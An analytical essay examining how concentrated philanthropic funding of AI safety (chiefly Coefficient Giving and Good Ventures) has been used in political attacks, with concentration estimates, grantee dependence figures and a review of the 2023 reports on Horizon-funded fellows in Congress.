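# Concentrated philanthropic funding of AI safety as a target for political attack

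## Who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. A few donors fund a large part of the field's nonprofit work, and opponents have used this to attack the field. On 14 September 2026, for instance, Kevin Bass (2026), a commentator on the social network X, attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. Bass argued that METR could not judge the AI company Anthropic independently because the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz holds Anthropic shares and funds the organisations around METR. Bass did not dispute any of METR's results, and asked Congress to investigate.

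METR lists many donors on its website, and neither Moskovitz's foundation nor the grantmaker that advises it is among them. The list is incomplete (it ends with "many others"), and it includes the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, a donor advisory whose early running costs the same grantmaker helped to pay. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. The charge that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is therefore literally wrong. Whether it has any merit in a looser sense depends on how money gets from a donor to a safety organisation, and on who has a say along the way.

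### From donor to grantee

Moskovitz made a fortune at Facebook and later co-founded Asana, a software company. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Good Ventures and have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy. Good Ventures has no staff. The people who look for grantees work at Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and only about $4 million of other grants.

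Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a change intended to signal that it works for many donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the name change. Still, its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that it was fair for outsiders to assume the two were the same, though this was no longer quite true. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from its last year under the old name, Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for most of the grantmaking and covered the operating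 costs.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco, received a $5,160,000 grant in November 2022. Such grants depend on contributions to the Good Ventures Foundation. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a collection of the foundation's tax returns, lists $1.91 billion in contributions for the year to June 2023. Donors cannot take this money back, but they can still direct how it is used. Tuna is the foundation's president and Moskovitz is its secretary and treasurer, both unpaid.

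Next, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member (the "grant investigator") finds a possible grantee, talks to it and usually writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree to look closer, the investigator typically spends one to three months on the case and takes up about twenty hours of the grantee's time, asking what it wants to do, what might go wrong and what it would do with more or less money. The investigator then writes up the case for a manager and the senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. This is the current procedure, and the 2022 grant presumably went through a similar one.

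Coefficient Giving calls that decision "conditional approval" because the legal owner of the money still has to agree. The company that employs the investigators generally doesn't pay grants itself but recommends them to the body that will, here the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks and formally approves them. The foundation could refuse, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and most of the exceptions occurred because the grantee asked to cancel or delay the grant.

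That figure suggests that staff, not the donors, pick individual grantees, but it is only limited evidence. Staff have little reason to recommend a grant that the donors would not want to fund, so any refusals would mostly happen earlier, where nobody counts them. The donors also help govern the organisations that employ the staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the boards of the two organisations where most of its staff work, and Moskovitz sits on both boards. The donors also decide which fields get money at all. In 2024 they dropped several sub-causes, worth less than 5% of their annual giving, and stopped planning to enter new ones for the time being, as Open Philanthropy's staff relayed in *An update from Good Ventures*. The published procedure does not show how often Moskovitz or Tuna looks at an individual AI safety grant.

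### What the public can see

The grant to the Center appears in three public records. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* gives the amount, month and purpose, and Good Ventures has the same entry in its own database. Both organisations publish these entries voluntarily. The third record is the public tax return that American private foundations must file each year, which lists their grants.

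Most people see the returns through aggregators, which can be unreliable. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists the $5.16 million and a second grant to the Center, of $4.03 million, which is probably the support that Open Philanthropy dates to April 2023. But GrantExec files both under 2024, although the total assets it lists for the foundation match the return for the year to June 2023, and it places Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A critic who found only the 2022 grant would miss that Open Philanthropy later decided to end its support. In October 2023 it recommended a final $1,866,559 for the Center, enough for about a year of operations, and called this an "exit grant" (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant*).

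The voluntary databases are quicker and more informative than tax returns, but Coefficient Giving chooses what goes into them. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that the "vast majority" of grants appear, typically within a few months. Coefficient Giving leaves some out when publicity could endanger a grantee or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. This is a reasonable way to protect people, but it also means the missing grants are more likely than average to be political, and those are the grants critics most want to see.

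Some of the money moves less visibly, through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction, and then recommends grants from the account. The charity's tax return names the recipients but not the account-holder who recommended each grant. Coefficient Giving uses such funds at two large charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. This is probably the main reason Good Ventures reports $575 million of recommended grants for 2023, while the foundation's tax returns show charitable payments of $338 million for the year to June 2023 and $377 million for the following year. The different accounting years make the comparison inexact.

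The route a grant takes also affects the grantee's tax position. To qualify as public charities, American charities often have to show that enough of their support comes from the public. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that grants from its donor-advised funds count as public support, while grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not. A charity can therefore pass a test of broad support with grants that one grantmaker chose. Under the same guidance, grantees can decide whether to name Coefficient Giving as a funder in their research.

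Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, publishes every donation it receives of $70,000 or more. *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $451,000 from another funder that month.

### The other funders, and why there were so few

That other funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks panels of recommenders to divide up money, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn also gives directly. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and makes grants. Most of its money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who in 2021 gave it cryptocurrency then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Macroscopic Ventures is a smaller grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive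 Eric Schmidt, supports METR and Epoch AI.

Governments began funding AI safety work later. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical help. The AI companies employ safety researchers and also hire outside organizations. Epoch AI, for example, lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

Many of the early donors had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Oxford academics named the movement in 2011, but the worry about AI is older. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace that worry to two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but its focus shifted to the dangers in 2005. Nick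 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. A handful of private donors kept this early work going. Larger sums arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the field. Open Philanthropy soon became the main grantmaker.

Other funders stayed away from AI safety because a programme officer at an ordinary foundation would have had little basis for deciding what to fund. Campos and Schiff describe a field with no university programmes, credentials or record of success by which to tell a promising applicant from a hopeless one. The harm lay in the future, critics called it speculative, and nobody could measure progress against it the way an environmental funder measures water quality. Much of the attention to AI's harms went instead to bias, transparency and lost jobs.

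EA donors see a lack of other funders as a reason to give. Coefficient Giving picks causes by importance, tractability (how much money can help) and neglectedness (how little money a cause already gets). It also argues that competition gives AI companies too little reason to spend on safety, since they gain from moving fast while the risks fall on others. At least some of the concentration in funding therefore follows from how these donors choose causes, and there is no need to assume they kept other donors out.

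The first large donor to a field decides which people and questions the field grows around. Campos and Schiff write that the money let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", and they report the complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Critics can object to this influence even if they accept that it came about innocently.

### Three claims about the money

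A funding-based attack is an argument or official action against a field based on who funds it rather than on its findings. Bass's post is one example, and a subpoena to a foundation would be another. "Attack" here refers to the method and does not imply that the complaint is unfair. Such attacks can make three different claims, and the people making them often switch between them.

One criticism is that funders bias the work they pay for. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined who funds the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and found that many belong to one ecosystem with overlapping people and EA money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that Redwood Research, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36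 million grant and has Coefficient Giving as a funder. Facts like these are a reason to look for bias, but establishing it would take further evidence, such as a contract that gives the funder a say over results, a grantee that buried or softened a finding, or a pattern in which groups with this money reach conclusions that comparable groups without it do not.

The claim of bias matters most where outsiders cannot check the work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, partly because it cannot publish everything that bears on its safety. Readers of METR's reports therefore have to take more on trust than readers of a paper with open data. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they review or depending on it financially or operationally. The tie Bass has in mind is less direct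 and runs through a donor's investments.

The influence claim is that the donor has more political power than a private person should. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported for Fox News on critics who see a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. The useful evidence on this claim is lobbying disclosures, the drafting history of bills, who paid which adviser and whether the adviser disclosed it, and what the other side spent. Donors across the political spectrum pay for policy work in Washington, so critics also have to say what makes this case improper, whether secrecy, a broken rule or the scale of the spending. The quality of the safety research matters little to this claim, since a donor can be right about AI and still have too much power.

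The most far-reaching claim is that donors manufactured the concern, and that without their money there would be little or no serious worry about AI. Bass accuses the safety groups of "selling the problem, and then selling the solution", and holds that the alarm grows louder whatever the facts are. This claim can be tested by checking when the worry began and whether people who get none of the money share it. The strong version fails on timing, because Yudkowsky's institute turned to the dangers ten years before Open Philanthropy's first grants. A weaker version, that money spread an existing worry, is much harder to dismiss. In May 2023, half a year after a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy that helped keep it running, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. But the signatories included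 hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies, who did not need grants. To show that donors manufactured the signatories' concern, a critic would need evidence that they would not have held it otherwise.

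## How concentrated the money is

All three claims become more plausible as more of the money comes from one donor. One donor can dominate a whole field's funding or a single organisation's income, and the second can happen even in a field with many donors.

### The field as a whole

In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the AI safety movement, published a map of the field's funding that attributes nearly $2.9 billion to five sources. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already used her earlier total of over $1 billion to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured, as Fortune (2025) reported.

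Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each source's percentage share of the total and add up the squares, which gives large shares extra weight. A field with a single donor scores 10,000, and a field with five equal donors scores 2,000.

| Source | $ million | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2,034.0 | 70.66 | 4,993 |
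| Future of Life Institute network | 486.2 | 16.89 | 285 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 216.0 | 7.50 | 56 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 112.4 | 3.90 | 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 30.0 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Total | 2,878.6 | 100 | 5,350 |

The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines define a market as highly concentrated if its index score is above 1,800. The 2010 version set the threshold at 2,500. AI safety funding scores 5,350, far above both. But the guidelines are for judging whether mergers could harm competition, for instance by raising prices, and they set no threshold for when a donor can steer a field of research. The index also adds little to Coefficient Giving's share of the funding, which alone accounts for 4,993 of the 5,350 points.

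The 71% is less reliable than it looks because the total mixes past grants, transfers between affiliated bodies and money that funders expect to commit during 2026. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. If $1 billion of the map's figure is money for that year, leaving it out would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 55% and the index to about 3,870. That adjustment is probably too large, because much of the money had already been committed by October (Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone), and a fair version would also leave out what the other funders plan to give in 2026.

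Transfers between affiliated bodies may have the opposite effect. They bring no new money into the field, so if most of them happened inside the Future of Life Institute network, the map understates Coefficient Giving's share. Removing that network entirely, the most extreme correction possible, would raise the share to 85%.

Weiss-Blatt also set aside $868 million as uncertain. If all of it came from Coefficient Giving, the index would rise to about 6,210. If it came from many small donors, the index would fall to about 3,160, still well above the guidelines' threshold. Getting the index down to roughly that threshold takes two unlikely assumptions together. Removing the $1 billion for 2026 and also dividing the whole $868 million among small donors gives about 1,810. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that one grantmaker dominates this kind of giving, though the exact percentage is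 uncertain.

The map's 71% is the share of funding that Coefficient Giving directs, and some of that money now comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 at over $1 billion across all causes, with over $200 million of it from donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures. If the AI grants on the map had the same mix, Moskovitz and Tuna's own share of the field would be nearer 57%. That figure is more relevant to the complaint that a couple of billionaires have too much power, but the 71% matters more to a researcher who needs a grant, since the same staff choose the grantees regardless of whose money it is.

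### Where the lower estimates come from

Some estimates of the same funder's share are much lower. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts it at "roughly 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding", based on about $336 million in grants since 2017. The article gives no source or method for the percentage. It also describes the $336 million inconsistently, once as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety and once as its spending on all causes since 2011. The second description cannot be right, because Stan reported that Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014.

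The $336 million matches the total for AI safety grants in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a blog post last updated in January 2025. The post takes its figure from Open Philanthropy's grants database, where all grants total $2.8 billion. It doesn't state what share of the field's funding this was, and its estimates of what other sources spent around 2023 can produce a high share or a low one.

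In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, about $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' total was 57%. The post also lists other sources worth about $65 million. The largest is $32 million for the safety teams inside four AI companies, an estimate that multiplies each team's guessed size by about twice a typical salary. Two grant programmes that companies announced late in the year add $20 million, and academic funding adds $11 million. Including all these sources lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 32%.

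The post also mentions £100 million (about $125 million) that the British government announced in April 2023 for a new AI taskforce. The post's summary of other sources doesn't include this money, but a reader could easily add it.

| Money counted for 2023 | Total ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's share | HHI (companies' own teams as one source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three grantmaking funds | 80 | 57% | 4,700 |
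| Plus companies, universities and smaller donors | 145 | 32% | 2,100 |
| Plus the British taskforce | 270 | 17% | 2,700 |

The estimates of "about 60%" and "30 to 40%" can therefore both describe the same grants in the same year. The index goes back up in the last row because the British government becomes the largest source, with 46% of the total. That row is the least reliable because it counts a one-off announcement alongside a year's spending. The company figure is also uncertain. The post gives a range of $19 million to $54 million, which is enough to move Open Philanthropy's share in the middle row between 27% and 35%.

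The right total for calculating a donor's share of funding depends on the criticism. If the claim is that nonprofits depend too heavily on their main donor to risk offending it, the total should exclude the companies' own safety teams, because a salary at Google DeepMind doesn't help a nonprofit that has lost its grant. If the claim is that one donor pays for most of the world's work on AI risk, the total has to include those teams and government funding. Critics of the field sometimes support the second claim with the donor's high share of the first total.

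The main donor's share depends as much on how the field is defined as on which funders are counted. The blog post leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. Campos and Schiff likewise separate the effort against extreme risks from the older, broader field of AI ethics, and they define that effort as work done "through and with private philanthropy". Under a definition like that, government money cannot lower the main donor's share.

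Even among private donors, the measured concentration depends on which work is counted. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about twenty times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's own AI commitments that year were $168 million, or 22% to 37% of that total. However, the $168 million covers technical safety, security and field-building, while the wider estimate may also include policy work. Coefficient Giving concedes in the same article that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and gives this as a reason for other donors to join.

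### How fast the total is growing

AI safety funding has grown so quickly that an estimate from 2023 is a poor guide to 2026. The blog post cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. Coefficient Giving reports AI commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and expects over $1 billion for 2026. Those three years add up to about $1.5 billion, which is three-quarters of the cumulative total Weiss-Blatt's map shows for Coefficient Giving, if both count the same kinds of grant. A comparison that stops at 2024 would therefore miss most of the money.

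The 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. According to Stan, he expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, about half of it to health charities that GiveWell recommends. Over $1 billion for AI safety would use up the other half, yet Coefficient Giving also funds farm animal welfare and had put more than $150 million into biosecurity by the time it published the AI figure. The AI figure may count multi-year grants in full when staff approve them, while Berger may have meant money paid out during the year. The plans may also have grown.

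Funders can pay a grant long after approving it. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and Epoch AI lists $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third of that. People mapping the field can easily add one funder's approvals to another's payments, which makes the first funder look bigger than it is in that year.

Much of the growth now comes from large single grants. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2024. Most of its grants over $20 million for AI safety, biosecurity and related risks date from 2026.

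### Two grantees that publish their donors

For an individual organisation, the useful measure is the share of income that would remain without its largest donor, but few grantees publish enough to calculate it. Epoch AI does, in *Funders*, which has entries going back to June 2022. The entries with stated amounts total about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, so 4% would remain without it. The October payment is a large part of the total, but Coefficient Giving's share is still 93% when that month's donations are excluded.

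The list omits gifts under $70,000, gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and excludes income other than donations, such as contracts. But Epoch AI says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so contracts and other income make up less than half. Even if they made up almost half, Coefficient Giving would still supply nearly 50% of Epoch AI's total income.

MATS trains people who want to start a career in AI safety research. Its *Financial Transparency* lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied $20.0 million of that, or 96%.

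The MATS page also shows how donor-advised funds can hide concentration. The $20.0 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Good Ventures Foundation. Treating each payer as a separate source gives MATS an HHI of about 4,000, while grouping them by who recommended the grants gives about 9,200. MATS names Coefficient Giving next to the payments from the first two payers, so anyone can make this correction.

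MATS's funding looked less concentrated in 2024, when Coefficient Giving accounted for about 65% of its $6.2 million in cash donations. Other donors gave $2.2 million that year but only $0.9 million in 2025, while the money from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures grew fivefold. The 2024 figures may also overstate how diverse the funding was. The largest other source, at $1.5 million, was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had been MATS's legal home until MATS became independent. Some of that money may have been MATS's own earlier funds moving to its new account. Excluding the $1.5 million, Coefficient Giving's share in 2024 was 85%.

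A single year's figures can mislead because big grants arrive irregularly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, but spent $2.9 million in 2024. Its largest donor's share of income in 2024 would be almost useless for identifying who was funding its work. Epoch AI's list is better evidence of dependence because it covers more than four years.

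The figures for Epoch AI and MATS show how far dependence can go, but they cannot show what is typical, because Coefficient Giving picked both as groups it wanted to grow. Other grantees depend on it less. The Center for AI Safety, for example, got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

Coefficient Giving reports that many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. This is hard for organisations that grow quickly. Under the new grant, Epoch AI would need more than $22 million a year from other sources to keep Coefficient Giving below half of its income. The other donors Epoch AI lists have given about $2.2 million in total since 2022.

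### The people who decide

Few people make independent choices about AI safety funding, though a field with one large donor could still have many. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, roughly guesses that "maybe 30 to 60" people in the world do this work. An annual budget of $1 billion would then come to between $17 million and $33 million per person.

Coefficient Giving has also cut the number of people involved in each decision, and says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It wants to move faster because its staff think very powerful AI may be only a few years away. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions help grantees but give colleagues fewer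 chances to object.

So few people may share the same blind spots, and no other funder is large enough to make up for a mistake. Coefficient Giving, for example, has said it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it was still catching up. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that research.

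## The 2023 reports on funded fellows in congressional offices

Open Philanthropy's money also reached people who worked inside the US government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, trains specialists in fields such as AI and biotechnology, helps them find temporary posts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays them while they are there. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made these fellows a national story on 13 October 2023. Senator Ted Cruz cited the article in a 2024 inquiry, and critics were still reusing its quotations in 2025.

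Congressional offices take staff paid by outside funders because they have few experts of their own. Irwin (2026) reported in the newsletter Transformer that, as late as October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI.

### How an outside group pays a government worker

Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It then trains them, which in 2023 meant about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online classes on how policymaking works, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

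Next, the fellows look for a host. Horizon introduces them to offices and helps with applications, but the fellow decides where to apply and the office decides whether to make an offer. Horizon starts paying when the fellow starts work, and the host directs and supervises that work. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior fellows, who were mainly recent graduates. A placement lasted one or two years.

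Horizon therefore has the most control when it decides who gets into the programme. After that, the office decides how much important work its fellow gets.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits under a written agreement. The outside employer often keeps paying the salary, but the agency can reimburse some or all of it.

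Jason Matheny, a White House official who had earlier founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from the centre. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding at the time, so Buchanan did move from a donor-funded centre to the White House, but taxpayers covered his salary there. Buchanan told the newspaper he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

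Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the federal personnel office, which Cruz complained about in a letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). This makes it hard for outsiders to find out who is paying whom. The borrowed staff are subject to the conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees, which bar them from matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. A Horizon fellow's employer would be Horizon, so these laws do not obviously cover the interests of Horizon's donors.

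Politico reported that the 1970 Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Lazzaro (2023) repeated this four days later in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and later reports did the same. The claim appears to be mistaken, because the Act's definition of a federal agency includes executive agencies and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators, representatives or committees. Those offices take fellows under their own chamber's rules.

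Senate Rule 41 requires anyone from outside the federal payroll who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If an outside source pays someone for more than four weeks of work, the supervisor must tell the Senate's ethics committee who is paying and how much. For a Horizon fellow, the supervisor would again name Horizon, and a reader would still have to look up Horizon's donors. House ethics guidance allows fellowships that mainly educate the fellow, but offices may not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor in other ways.

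The mix-up matters because the fellows in senators' offices, who caused most of the controversy, could stay even if Congress repealed the 1970 Act.

### What Politico reported

Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The article identifies six congressional hosts.

| Host | Fellow's field | The host's reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
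| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on AI licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under the committee's policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on policy related to a law on chips and science, and has since joined the staff |

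Six placements fall far short of the takeover of Washington that the headline described, but they were unusually good ones. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, and Blumenthal had just published a plan to license AI companies. Current and former fellows had also gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

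Bordelon traced the money to Open Philanthropy, which had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to a later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon had other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but in 2023 it was reasonable to call its fellows Open Philanthropy-funded.

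The article quoted two ethics experts. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. Stretton described the fellows as staffers the AI industry was "inserting" into Congress. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary because he thought it looked like an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

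Skaggs has the stronger complaint. Horizon published its fellows' names and placements, and Bordelon used its website to find them. But someone meeting a "Horizon fellow" in a Senate office would have had no particular reason to think of Moskovitz. Disclosing the main donor would be little burden to Horizon and would let an office judge whether the connection mattered.

Stretton's description depends on treating Open Philanthropy as part of the AI industry, and Politico had several grounds for doing so. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's company. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president,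 Daniela Amodei. Blumenthal's fellow came to Congress straight from OpenAI.

Levine replied that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and was not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. These replies mostly address personal financial gain. A donor who seeks no personal profit can still have friends at a company and think well of it, which is enough reason to ask what the fellows were working on.

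### Licensing and the harms of present AI

Politico pointed to licensing as a possible case of the fellows advancing a policy that AI companies wanted. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected this to entrench the market leaders, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Levine argued that such rules would instead give smaller companies an advantage, because they would burden only the companies with the most powerful models.

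Both effects could be real, since a licence might cost OpenAI a good deal this year and still keep out a start-up that wants to build a comparable model in three years. The net effect would depend on the law's thresholds and the cost of compliance, and the article estimates neither. The two companies also disagreed about licensing, so a fellow would have had trouble pleasing both. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

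Raji also worried more broadly that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI systems were already causing, such as bias, misinformation and weaker privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shared this worry and argued that Congress might pay attention to AI only once. On that view, every hearing about extinction takes time from problems people already have. A spokesperson for RAND, a large policy research institute that also received Open Philanthropy money, replied that analysts can and should discuss both extinction and current harms.

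Good evidence that one topic crowds out the other would be a bill on bias or privacy that an office dropped after its fellow arrived, or a hearing that changed subject. Bordelon reported no such case. Critics also had some access to Congress. Raji had attended the Senate's AI forum the month before, and in late September a group of civil society organisations briefed congressional staff on AI and civil rights, with Senator Cory Booker present. But Raji argued that Open Philanthropy's side was much better funded and coordinated. This was plausible, at least on funding, since CSET alone had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants.

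### Horizon's replies

Zwetsloot defended Horizon in 2023, saying it had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and did not send fellows to particular offices. It also had a written policy of refusing money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still running the programme as Open Philanthropy consultants.

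A Google document that Bordelon found, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, complicates the denial of screening. It invited candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that ideological diversity was valued and no particular worldview was required, and Horizon's later web page dropped the line about shared interests. The programme may never have rejected anyone for disagreeing, but it began by advertising for people who cared about the funder's topics, which can shape the pool of applicants before any screening takes place.

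Fellows' actual views are better evidence than recruitment rules. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and the newspaper noted that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy AI regulation. This counts against there being a disciplined network, but nobody has surveyed the fellows or compared them with other technology staff in Congress.

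Horizon also points to its range of hosts and donors. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has taken fellows too. These placements are good evidence against the view that Horizon is a Democratic operation. They do little to answer Bordelon's complaint, which was never about party, since a donor who wanted Congress to worry about advanced AI would want help from both sides.

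The policy on donations is similarly limited. It protects fellows from a donor who demands a particular bill, but a donor who likes the kind of people Horizon already picks doesn't need to make demands. The Washington Examiner noted in its 2026 article that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that this can still give wealthy donors' preferences more weight.

### Whether a fellow changed a bill

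Politico noted that an Open Philanthropy web page had described "drafting legislation" as part of the fellows' work, and photographs showed at least two of them at the Senate's closed AI forum. The fellows were clearly in a position to influence legislation. Showing that one of them did so would require more evidence, such as a draft or email in which a fellow introduced a clause, or an account from a colleague who was there. The senator's earlier position would also matter, since an office may ask for an AI fellow because it already plans to write an AI bill.

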